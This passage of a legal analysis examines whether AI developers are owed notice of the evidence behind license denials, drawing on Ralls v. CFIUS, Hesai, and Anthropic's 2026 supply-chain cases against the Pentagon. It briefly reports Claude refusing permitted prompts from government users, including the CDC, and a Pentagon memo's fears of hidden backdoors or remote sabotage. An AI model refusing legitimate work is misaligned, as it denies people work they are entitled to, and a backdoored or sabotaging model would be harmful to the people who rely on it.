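Under the statute, the President's decision to block a deal and the findings behind it "shall not be subject to judicial review." In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2013), District Judge Amy Berman Jackson called the text "not the least bit ambiguous" about the role of the courts. She dismissed most of Ralls's claims but let the due process claim continue, then rejected it in October 2013. In her view, Ralls had bought the companies knowing that the President might veto the purchase, and its meetings with CFIUS had given it enough of a hearing.

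The appeals court agreed with her that the due process claim could go ahead. It required "clear and convincing" evidence that Congress meant to shut out constitutional claims, much as the Supreme Court had in *Webster v. Doe*. In its own earlier case, *Ralpho v. Bell* (1977), the court had heard a claimant's objection that a commission used secret evidence, even though Congress had made the commission's decisions on war-damage claims in Micronesia final and unreviewable. The judges read the CFIUS provision the same way: it barred review of the President's decision to block a deal, but not of the procedure that led to it.

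Government lawyers argued that the decision to tell Ralls so little was one of the presidential actions that courts cannot review. They also argued that Congress had reserved oversight for itself by requiring reports. The court did not find the second argument persuasive, because the report was annual and arrived after the fact.

The government also objected that national security is a political question, which judges must leave to the elected branches. The court agreed that it could not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous, but Ralls had asked only whether it was entitled to see and answer the evidence, and courts routinely decide questions about fair procedure. An AI developer could rely on the same distinction, because a judge who would not rule on whether a model is too dangerous to release can still rule on whether the agency showed the developer its evidence. Export law also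 restricts judicial review less than the CFIUS statute did, since section 4821 does not bar it altogether.

The decision also helps with the mootness problem that faced Legion's suit. The August CFIUS order lasted only 57 days before the President's order replaced it, but the court let Ralls challenge it under an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review." The D.C. Circuit treats government actions that typically last less than two years as too short to litigate fully. The court also required only some likelihood that CFIUS would treat Ralls the same way again, and Ralls planned to buy more wind farms. Anthropic, which releases new models regularly, could have made a similar argument that it was likely to face another license requirement like the one that lasted 18 days. But it would have had difficulty showing that such requirements typically last less than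 two years, because an is-informed letter has no expiry date and may stay in force for years, while a CFIUS order of this kind could by law last at most 90 days.

### Property that Ralls bought without asking first

The government did not dispute that Ralls had acquired property under Oregon law. It argued that the property was too uncertain for constitutional protection because Ralls knew the President could undo the purchase. The court answered that Ralls's rights became complete when the deal closed. Nothing in Oregon law made them conditional, and the federal government could not avoid its due process obligations by announcing in advance that it might take property.

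Ralls also had not given up its rights by failing to seek approval first, because the regulations allowed it to file afterwards. The court added that a party who ignores an adequate procedure may lose the right to complain about it, but does not lose the property.

The government relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a case from the Iran hostage crisis. An American company had obtained a court order tying up Iranian assets to secure its claims, and President Carter canceled such orders as part of the deal that freed the hostages. The Supreme Court found the company's interest too contingent to support a claim for compensation, because it depended on a Treasury license that the government could revoke at any time. The D.C. Circuit distinguished that interest from Ralls's outright ownership. This distinction should worry an AI developer more than any other part of the opinion, because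 a developer's permission to release a model may well come from a revocable license.

### The three-part rule and the terrorist-designation cases

The court took its rule from cases about groups that the Secretary of State had designated as foreign terrorist organizations. A designation cuts a group off from its American bank accounts. The statute gave the group no notice beforehand and no chance to comment on the evidence.

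In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the group that sued had a small bank account in the United States. The D.C. Circuit held that the Secretary had to tell the group about the proposed designation, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The Secretary could delay notice until after the designation by showing that earlier notice would harm security or foreign policy. The judges acknowledged that they did not know whether the group could have changed the Secretary's mind, but they could not assume that it would have failed when it had been denied these procedures. They left the designation in place while the Secretary provided them.

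The People's Mojahedin, a related Iranian group, won a similar ruling in 2010. It had asked the State Department to remove it from the list, and the department had refused without first showing it the unclassified evidence. The court sent the case back and rejected the argument that nothing the group could have said would have changed the decision. The State Department took the group off the list in September 2012, but the group had also lobbied hard in Washington, so disclosure may not have been the reason.

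*Ralls* extended this protection to a company facing a presidential order. Due process requires, "at the least," that the government give the affected party:

- notice of the official action;
- access to the unclassified evidence on which the official relied;
- an opportunity to rebut that evidence.

The President had to ensure that Ralls received notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and an opportunity to rebut that evidence before he prohibited its purchase. Ralls's earlier meetings with CFIUS did not count as an opportunity to rebut, because the company could not tailor its presentation to concerns it had never heard. A 2026 decision applied the rule to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors.

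The D.C. Circuit also said that due process does not require the government to disclose classified information supporting its action. The President did not have to reveal his thinking on sensitive questions either, and could have CFIUS make the required disclosures. The opinion does not discuss whether the government must write an unclassified summary or show the classified file to a lawyer with a clearance. The court recited the Mathews test but did not use it to weigh either substitute for disclosure.

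The government may withhold classified evidence from the company, but *Ralls* did not settle whether it may decide a case on that evidence alone. In the 2010 *People's Mojahedin* decision, the court noted that its earlier designation cases had not settled the question either, because the unclassified evidence had been enough to uphold the result each time.

### 3,487 pages and a settlement

The case went back to Judge Jackson, who ordered CFIUS in November 2014 to give Ralls the unclassified material, as the law firm Wiley describes in *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* (2014). CFIUS had to list anything it withheld under executive privilege, which protects some internal government deliberations, and Ralls could contest each claim. Ralls could then answer the evidence in writing, CFIUS would make a new recommendation, and the President could confirm, change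 or withdraw his order.

The order stayed in force in the meantime. Judge Jackson refused to let Ralls sell the companies for $50,000, less than one percent of their recorded value.

On November 21, CFIUS gave Ralls 3,487 pages and claimed privilege for parts of only two documents. The narrow claim surprised the law firm Mayer Brown, whose account appeared on Mondaq. Wiley had thought a privilege claim very likely but left open how much the government would try to withhold. The page count does not show how much of the material explained the President's decision. But after showing Ralls none of the unclassified file for more than two years, CFIUS released nearly all of it within about two weeks of an order. CFIUS therefore could not have justified withholding the whole file on the ground that every page contained a secret.

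No court determined whether the disclosure made a difference. The parties agreed to drop the litigation in early November 2015 (Welitzkin, 2015, *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS*). CFIUS let Ralls sell the development rights to an investor that CFIUS had approved by name (Martin, 2015, *CFIUS*). The buyer was an Atlanta physician whom Ralls chose, according to fDi Intelligence. The parties did not disclose whether the government paid Ralls anything.

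Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* offers a plausible explanation for the deal. Ralls had won a point of principle that helped its affiliate's reputation in China, and would probably have lost on national security. The government also had reason to settle, because the judge might have ruled that CFIUS couldn't issue binding orders without the President. CFIUS used the threat of such orders to win concessions from other companies. If Steptoe is right, at least some of Ralls's bargaining power came from the dispute over CFIUS's legal authority rather than from the 3,487 pages.

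### What Congress added in 2018

Congress rewrote much of the CFIUS statute in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. The provision on lawsuits, now 50 U.S.C. 4565(e), still bars courts from reviewing the President's actions and findings, and it sends any lawsuit over a CFIUS action or finding directly to the D.C. Circuit. Congress knew about *Ralls* by then and did not add the explicit ban on constitutional claims that the court had found missing.

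The new text also requires the government to submit "protected information in the administrative record" ex parte and in camera if the court determines that it is necessary to resolve the case. The court must keep the information under seal, and the company does not see it. Protected information includes classified material and anything subject to privilege "or protections under any provision of law." That could cover a rival's trade secrets or another company's confidential filing with CFIUS.

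The *Ralls* rule governs what the government must show a company before deciding, while section 4565(e) governs what a judge may read in a later lawsuit. Congress could not have repealed the *Ralls* rule by statute anyway, because the rule is constitutional. The two could still conflict over evidence that is unclassified but legally protected. Read literally, *Ralls* gives the company access to that evidence, while section 4565(e) lets only the judge see it. A court might decide that Congress has identified a legitimate reason for secrecy that the *Ralls* opinion did not consider, or it might seek a compromise such as a protective order.

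Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel could have tested the provision. They filed in the D.C. Circuit in January 2025 after President Biden blocked their merger, and argued that he had made up his mind for political reasons before the review was over. President Trump allowed the merger that June, before the court ruled.

Section 4565(e) covers only CFIUS cases, such as a foreign fund's attempt to buy a stake in a developer, so it would not apply to an ordinary AI license denial. Congress could copy it into a licensing statute, but the result would be very different from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would give the developer everything the Secretary relied on.

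### The rule applied to an AI license

*Ralls* protects what a company already has. The strength of a developer's claim therefore depends on its position when the agency acts.

| Developer's position | Closest case | Claim to the unclassified evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Already sells the model when a new restriction stops it | *Ralls* | Strong |
| Holds a license that the agency may revoke only for stated reasons | *Bell v. Burson* | Strong |
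| Holds a license that the agency may revoke at any time | *Dames & Moore* | Doubtful |
| Applies for a first license | *Roth* | Weak, unless the statute fixes the criteria |

Anthropic was in the first position in June 2026. If a court had applied *Ralls*, Commerce would have had to hand over any unclassified reports it relied on, including those from companies other than Amazon. Those reports might have contained trade secrets, which *Ralls* does not address. The court might also have let Commerce wait until after the shutdown, as the 2001 decision allows when early notice would do harm.

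*Dames & Moore* makes the third position uncertain, though not hopeless, because the case concerned compensation and the Supreme Court deliberately limited it to its facts. Still, officials who wanted to withhold their evidence would have good reason to make every AI license revocable at will.

A first-time applicant would have to argue that it already owns the model and spent a great deal to train it. The agency would reply that the denial takes nothing away, since the developer keeps the model and only lacks permission to release it. *Ralls* is of limited help to the applicant because the President had forced a sale. The earlier CFIUS orders look more like a license denial, since they stopped Ralls from using land it still owned. The appeals court revived Ralls's challenge to those orders but left the merits to Judge Jackson, and the case settled before she ruled on them.

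The difference between owners and applicants gives companies a reason to act before they seek approval. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, predicted that some companies would close their deals before filing so that they would have property to defend. She also noted that CFIUS could respond by requiring companies to file first, and in 2018 Congress made advance filing mandatory for some deals. The incentive would be more harmful in AI, because a developer can't take back published model weights the way a company can resell a wind farm. Congress would therefore have good reason to require approval before release, which MONITOR would do. Such a statute should give applicants their own right to the evidence, since *Ralls* probably won't.

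Even a developer with a strong claim may get little from it if nearly all the evidence is classified. If the unclassified file consists of the developer's own application and published safety report, and the classified file contains the government's test of the model, the agency could comply with all three parts of the rule and tell the developer almost nothing new. Wiley doubted that the unclassified material would help even Ralls understand and address the government's concerns. Some denials have no unclassified basis at all, as was true for several pilots.

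The rule is more useful when a report mixes secret and ordinary information. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, so a developer can ask for the unclassified portions. A test report's attack methods may be secret while its date, the version of the model and the list of active safeguards are not. A developer that suspects the testers switched off a safeguard needs those details. How much it receives depends on how carefully officials marked the report. The order forbids them to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but a developer that cannot see the text can rarely prove that they did.

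### Objections to the rule

The government argued that the terrorist-designation cases were a poor model for CFIUS because the designation statute requires the Secretary to compile a record for a court to review, whereas Congress had left decisions on foreign investment to the President's discretion. The court replied that the right to the evidence comes from the Constitution, not the designation statute. If anything, the lack of procedure in both statutes made the cases more alike. This reasoning is convincing within its limits, and it should apply to an AI licensing law that gives an agency broad discretion, provided the developer has property at stake.

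Disclosing unclassified evidence can still reveal a secret if someone combines harmless facts. For example, a list of the tests an agency ran might show a foreign government what the agency fears. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new. This addresses the security concern but also lets officials withhold more of the file from a company.

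Wakeman also considered whether the decision would encourage companies to fight CFIUS to the end so they could obtain the evidence. She wrote that they have a strong reason not to, because a company that loses becomes publicly known as a threat to national security. Of 168 full CFIUS investigations between 2008 and 2012, 38 ended early because the companies withdrew, and only Ralls's case reached the President.

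Companies have the opposite complaint, that the rule gives them the evidence that matters least. The D.C. Circuit answered this in 2001, when it declined to make the executive branch breach the security it is supposed to protect. That is a good reason to withhold the raw file from a company, but a weaker reason to refuse a summary, which can leave out the source and the method. The words "at the least" leave room for a developer to ask for a summary, particularly if it stands to lose far more than a small bank account.

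The remedy is open to criticism too. Ralls proved a constitutional violation but got only a chance to persuade the same officials, while the order against it remained in force. Courts are understandably reluctant to suspend such an order, since doing so might expose the public to the danger the President had identified. But the litigation lasted three years. Although a wind farm site keeps much of its value over that time, an AI model would be obsolete long before its developer had finished reviewing the evidence.

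## When the evidence must be shown, in Hesai and the Anthropic supply-chain cases

Under *Ralls*, the government must show a company its unclassified evidence before it acts. That rule comes from terrorist-designation cases, which let officials act first if early notice would do harm. Three rulings in August and September 2026 addressed how strong the reason for acting first must be. Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, won on August 18 because the Pentagon had no specific reason for withholding early notice. Anthropic won in California on August 27 on similar grounds. It lost in Washington on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic's products at once and hear the company afterward.

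In each of these cases, the Pentagon labeled a company a security risk and cut it off from government business. None involved a license, but a developer facing an AI license denial would be in much the same position, since the agency would be acting on its own view of a danger and on a file the developer had not read.

### When a damaging label counts as a loss of liberty

The Secretary of Defense must publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Hesai, whose sensors help cars measure distances, was first listed in January 2024 and sued that May. On October 15 the Secretary withdrew the designation and immediately issued a new one with more grounds and more evidence. Hesai saw the unclassified record only after the new decision was final.

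Unlike Ralls, Hesai could not point to property that the government had taken. Its reputation had suffered, but under *Paul v. Davis* that alone is not enough. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which damage to reputation counts as a loss of liberty if the government also takes away a legal right. The doctrine comes from *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding anyone to sell alcohol to a particular woman. The notices disgraced her and removed a right that everyone else had.

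Federal law automatically bars companies on the Pentagon's list from contracts with the Defense and Homeland Security departments and from some Energy Department funding. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract or grant it wanted. Garcia replied that losing the right to be considered was enough. In *Constantineau*, the Supreme Court did not ask whether a woman barred from buying alcohol had planned to buy any.

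A company can also show stigma-plus if the label is damaging enough to broadly shut it out of its trade. The drone maker DJI, which is on the same list, relied only on that theory and lost on August 14 because it still led its market. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that DJI had forfeited the automatic-exclusion argument, which succeeded for Hesai four days later.

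DJI did win on another point. The Secretary had blacked out his entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defense industry and had given the full version only to the judge. The district court upheld the finding on the unclassified record alone, without looking at the full version. The appeals court held that this was a mistake and sent the case back. An agency that puts its real reasons in the classified part of a report therefore can't count on the unclassified part to support the decision.

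For AI licensing, stigma-plus is most useful to a first-time applicant, who may have no property interest in the license. If an agency announces that a model is too dangerous to release, and another law automatically bars the makers of such models from federal contracts, the developer could bring the same claim as Hesai. The claim is much weaker if the refusal has no further consequence, because where everyone needs a license, the developer has not lost a right that others still have. An agency could also avoid the stigma by keeping the denial confidential, though a developer whose customers are pressing for the model might find it hard to keep the denial secret.

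### The reason for delay has to fit the case

Garcia held that the Secretary had to follow the *Ralls* rule before the designation, unless he could show a "particularized" need to wait. The Secretary first argued that the list serves national security, but the D.C. Circuit had rejected a similar argument in *National Council of Resistance of Iran*. National security can justify protecting classified material, but it does not by itself justify late notice.

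The Secretary also argued that a company that knew it was about to be listed might spin off assets or conceal its owners to hide its ties to the Chinese government. That worry is reasonable for some companies, but Hesai is publicly traded and had already been on the list for months, so any reason it had to hide its ties existed before the October decision. Garcia contrasted Hesai's situation with *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning because someone could have moved, hidden or destroyed it first.

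Model weights resemble the yacht in this respect. A developer that learned an agency planned to forbid a release could publish the weights before the ban took effect, and nobody could get them back. If the developer had threatened to do that, the agency would have a good reason to act before giving notice. That reason would not apply to a developer that keeps the weights on its own computers and is cooperating with officials. The agency might still argue that customers could misuse the model during the notice period, but after *Hesai* it would need to explain why that was likely with this model.

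### No need to prove that the answer would have worked

The district court had ruled against Hesai because the company had not shown that earlier notice would have made a difference. The government repeated this argument on appeal, pointing out that Hesai had not said what evidence it would have submitted. Garcia refused to treat the error as harmless. The terrorist-designation cases had not required such proof. Under the court's general rule, an agency's "utter failure to comply" with a required procedure is harmless only if there is no uncertainty about its effect.

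The Pentagon could not rely on what Hesai knew about the first designation, because the second rested on new material. Hesai had lost the chance to submit its own evidence and to shape its arguments around the government's evidence. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if an agency denied it a license again after a second, undisclosed test.

Hesai's victory was limited because the court left the 2024 designation in force while the Secretary corrected the procedure, as it had done in the terrorist-designation cases. The Secretary had also put Hesai on a new list in June 2026, this time with published reasons. Garcia observed that the relisting arguably weakened the security argument for keeping the old designation, but also made removing it less important. The relisting did not make the case moot, because the old designation might still be causing harm and the Pentagon might again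 skip the advance notice. An agency should therefore not expect to end a lawsuit over a license denial by replacing it with a new denial.

### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions for military users but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or be labeled a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

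Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic and called the decision "final."

The Pentagon then acted under two procurement laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, allows the Secretary to exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. Anthropic received notice under both laws on March 4.

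Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under section 4713, so Anthropic filed a petition there on March 9. The same day, it sued in a federal trial court in California over the section 3252 designation and the two February announcements.

### What earlier notice would have corrected

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had a protected interest under the stigma-plus test, citing *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier. Hegseth had officially labeled Anthropic an adversary, and the government had barred the company from federal work and from dealings with defense contractors. Anthropic estimated that this would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

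The whole analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It was dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He also feared hidden backdoors, and "drift" as Anthropic fed new data to the model. Anthropic learned of this reasoning only through the litigation.

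Anthropic could have answered it quickly. Once the company has delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The model does not change by itself, and it cannot be patched like ordinary software, so updating it means training a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the military uses it, including on prompts that imitate real operations.

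The government did not contest any of this in court. Its lawyers dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that future models might contain flaws that testing would miss. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it had plenty of time to hear from Anthropic before acting on that concern. She concluded that the risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" that the company could easily have cleared up.

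This is unusually good evidence on the second factor of the Mathews test, the risk of error. Courts usually have to guess at that risk when an agency withholds its file. Here the lawsuit led to the file's disclosure, and the central technical claim failed as soon as the people who built the system could read it. An AI licensing agency could easily make the same kind of mistake, because a developer can change a commercial chatbot that runs on its own servers, but whether it can change a model after delivery depends on how the customer installed it.

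Michael had also written that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He later explained that this referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon could call for an exception to one of the company's restrictions. Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The record did not establish what concerned the executive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A short written exchange would at least have shown Hegseth that Anthropic disputed these points, even if it might not have changed his mind.

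### No secret to protect and no emergency

Government lawyers noted that section 3252 sometimes lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses, but Lin found no evidence that concern about sensitive information had stopped anyone from notifying Anthropic. The government had filed the entire administrative record on the court's public docket, so it could not plausibly claim that showing Anthropic the same pages in March would have endangered anyone.

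An agency with a truly classified file could avoid this problem, but it would still have to explain why it withheld the unclassified part. It would also need to be consistent, because if officials release a test report to defend a license denial in court or in the press, a judge will want to know why the developer could not read it before the denial.

Lin accepted that real emergencies justify acting before giving notice. In *Al Haramain*, a case about a frozen charity, the appeals court for California and other western states recognized that suspected terrorist funders might move their money if warned. There was no similar threat here. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

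Lin did not hold that every section 3252 designation needs advance notice. The law mainly targets hostile foreign suppliers, some of whom have no due process rights, and in other cases the government will be able to show an emergency. Anthropic was an American company with substantial federal business, and the government had shown no emergency. The Pentagon also admitted to procedural errors under section 3252, and she held that these errors were not harmless.

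Lin granted Anthropic broader relief than Hesai received, setting aside the designation and granting an injunction. She had also found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. A second round of notice and comment would probably not have cured those defects.

### Why notice afterward was enough in Washington

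Section 4713 ordinarily works much as *Ralls* requires. The agency must notify the supplier before deciding, describe the basis for the proposed exclusion as far as national security and law enforcement allow, and give the supplier 30 days to respond. Under the exception in subsection (c), if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the head of the agency may "temporarily delay" the notice and exclude the supplier straight away. The agency must then give notice as soon as practicable, promptly consider the supplier's response and make any appropriate changes.

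Hegseth invoked this exception. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination until March 19. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider. The Pentagon refused on June 3 and urged the court to decide the case rather than dismiss it as premature (MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026)).

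The court had already shown some sympathy for the government's timing. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military technology during an active conflict. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in an online collection of civil rights cases, quotes the order.

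In September, two of the three judges ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the rest of the reasoning was that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic after the exclusion took effect.

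Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had no valid claim of urgency under subsection (c) and so broke the statute's notice rule. The majority held that any error was harmless. By September the Pentagon had supplied its materials, read Anthropic's response and rejected it. Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could not show that an earlier one would have gone better.

This looks inconsistent with *Hesai*, where the same court refused to guess what an earlier response would have achieved. One difference is that Anthropic, unlike Hesai, had been through a reconsideration that tested its arguments. But a hearing before the decision is worth more than one afterward, partly because officials have not yet committed themselves. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before Anthropic saw any of the file, so his refusal to reverse it three months later is weak evidence of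 what he would have done with an open mind.

Another drawback of late hearings is that the agency can adjust its reasons once it knows the answer. Anthropic complained of this after the June refusal, in a filing that MLex reported. The Pentagon now denied that the exclusion had depended on a belief that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. Anthropic replied that the record showed the exclusion had depended on that belief, and that if the Pentagon had known all along that Anthropic had no such access, the exclusion was even more arbitrary.

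The claim of urgency is also open to question. Officials had been emailing Anthropic for months, and Hegseth threatened the designation a week before he signed it. He could easily have sent a four-page memo in that week. The Pentagon also allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which Anthropic argued contradicted the supposed danger. The government can fairly reply that an army cannot stop using a tool overnight but can stop relying on it further. Katsas could also point to a dispute over whether the contract restrictions covered Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. This was more specific than anything the Secretary offered in *Hesai*.

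### The majority and the dissent on "manipulate"

The judges disagreed mainly over what counts as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber." On this view, Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, even if its motives are good. Katsas noted that such restrictions had already blocked requests from government users more than once. The California record describes one episode, in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

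The majority's account of the risk makes it harder to see why immediate action was needed. If the danger lies in future training, it arises only when the Pentagon installs a new version, which is the reason Lin gave for hearing Anthropic first. The majority could answer that Claude's existing training might also make it refuse at a bad moment. That risk is real, but it exists with almost any AI model, so it would justify exclusion without notice in a great many cases.

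Judge Karen Henderson dissented. As Bot Mutiny reports, she read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and concluded that it covers only deliberate acts of subversion and deception. A contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes does not fit that description. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation of its own. (Clearinghouse summarizes her as saying that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which appears to be a slip.)

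Two commentaries agree with her about the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that contractors can no longer tell what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case.

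A broader legal definition leaves an agency with less to prove and a company with less to gain by answering. Henderson's reading would have required the Pentagon to have evidence that Anthropic might act deceptively, which the company could have disputed fact by fact. Under the majority's reading, much of the proof came from Anthropic's own description of how it trains Claude.

### What section 1327 does with secret evidence

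The rules for the court record are in 41 U.S.C. 1327(b), which governs petitions against section 4713 exclusions. The government must file the information on which the official relied. The company receives the unclassified part, apart from anything privileged or protected by another statute, with safeguards for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The government submits the following material only to the judges, ex parte and in camera:

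- classified information;
- sensitive security information, a category that comes from transportation security rules;
- privileged law enforcement information;
- information from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act;
- anything privileged or protected under another law.

The judges must keep this closed record under seal and never release it to the company, even if they cite it in their decision. When the case ends, they return the record to the government. The statute does not mention an unclassified summary or a lawyer with a security clearance for the company.

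Section 1327 also addresses whether the government may win on classified evidence alone, a question *Ralls* left open. It directs the court to set aside an exclusion that lacks substantial support in the record as a whole "or in classified information submitted to the court." This most naturally means that strong classified evidence can sustain an exclusion even if the unclassified evidence is weak. A company could still argue that the Constitution forbids this, because Congress also told the court to set aside exclusions that violate constitutional rights.

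A rival's trade secrets could fall under either of two provisions. The sentence on unclassified material suggests that the company may see them under suitable safeguards, for example through outside lawyers bound by a protective order. But if some other law protects the secrets, the last item on the list above would let only the judges see them. Congress did not say which provision prevails. If it borrowed this text for AI licensing, the ambiguity would come up often, because private evaluators will own many of the tests.

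The D.C. Circuit docket shows no classified filing in Anthropic's case, so the judges apparently did not need to apply these provisions. Section 1327 governs the record in court, after the agency has acted. Section 4713's notice rule determines what the company learns before the agency acts, and under subsection (c) the company may learn nothing.

### Whether the two Anthropic rulings conflict

| Case | Reason for acting first | When the company saw the unclassified reasons | Outcome |
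|---|---|---|---|
| Hesai | National security in general, and a fear that companies would hide their ties to China | After the decision was final | Notice should have come first, but the designation stays in force |
| Anthropic in California | National security in general | After it sued | Notice should have come first, and the court set the designation aside |
| Anthropic in Washington | Urgency under section 4713(c), during an active conflict | 15 days after it received notice | Later notice was enough, and the exclusion stays in force |

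The two Anthropic rulings do not conflict on what the statutes mean. Section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny. In early September, the government had similarly called the two designations "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)).

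The due process rulings are harder to reconcile. Section 4713(c) expressly allows delay, but a statute cannot reduce what the Constitution requires. The rulings differ partly because Lin was also reviewing the February announcements by Trump and Hegseth, which offered no hearing at any stage and extended the ban well beyond military systems. The rest of the difference seems to be factual. Both courts considered Michael's memo and the same few days in early March, but the D.C. Circuit found an emergency and Lin did not.

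*Hesai* remains good law in the D.C. Circuit, because one panel of that court cannot overrule another. The judges in Anthropic's case had probably seen it, since Anthropic sent them a new decision on August 19, the day after *Hesai*. The best reading of the rulings together is that an agency needs a reason to delay that is specific to the company and the moment, but the D.C. Circuit may accept a fairly modest one during a military conflict, particularly if the agency hands over its evidence within a few weeks.

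An agency that suspended an AI model over a new security flaw would cite the Anthropic ruling, and the developer would cite *Hesai*. The agency would have a weaker case if it had known about the flaw for months or had no procedure for reconsidering the suspension. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce could have claimed urgency, but Anthropic had no assurance like the one in section 4713(c) of seeing the reasons afterward. A first-time applicant should be able to insist on seeing the evidence beforehand, if it has a protected interest at all, because a model nobody is yet allowed to release rarely creates an emergency.

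### The rehearing petition and the appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still pending in mid-November. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) expects one here because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

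The government appealed a preliminary injunction that Lin issued earlier in the California case. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August 27 judgment. In an appeal of that judgment, the Ninth Circuit could rule on advance notice, or it could affirm on the retaliation or statutory claims without doing so. Similarly, if the full D.C. Circuit adopted Henderson's reading of "manipulate," it could set the exclusion aside without deciding when Anthropic should have seen the evidence.

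## Pilots and a charity shut out by wholly classified evidence

Hesai and Anthropic eventually read the unclassified reasons for the Pentagon's actions against them, but in some cases all the important facts are classified, and the affected party learns only the conclusion. The D.C. Circuit upheld such a decision against two Saudi pilots in 2004. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, required the Treasury Department to consider giving a charity an unclassified summary of the secret file or letting a lawyer with the necessary security clearance read it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Constitution lets an agency revoke a license based on evidence the holder could not see.

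### An engineer and the informants he never met

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that did secret work for the armed forces. In 1951 a military board revoked his security clearances over suspected Communist sympathies. At an appeal hearing in January 1952, he explained that the friends who had raised suspicion were his former wife's, and that he had visited the Russian Embassy to sell his company's products. The government called no witnesses. The appeal board relied on confidential reports that Greene never saw, and its members had apparently never met the informants or questioned the investigators.

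The appeal board cleared him for secret work anyway. In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy barred him from Navy secrets without another hearing. His company had to let him go, and he could not find other work as an aeronautical engineer.

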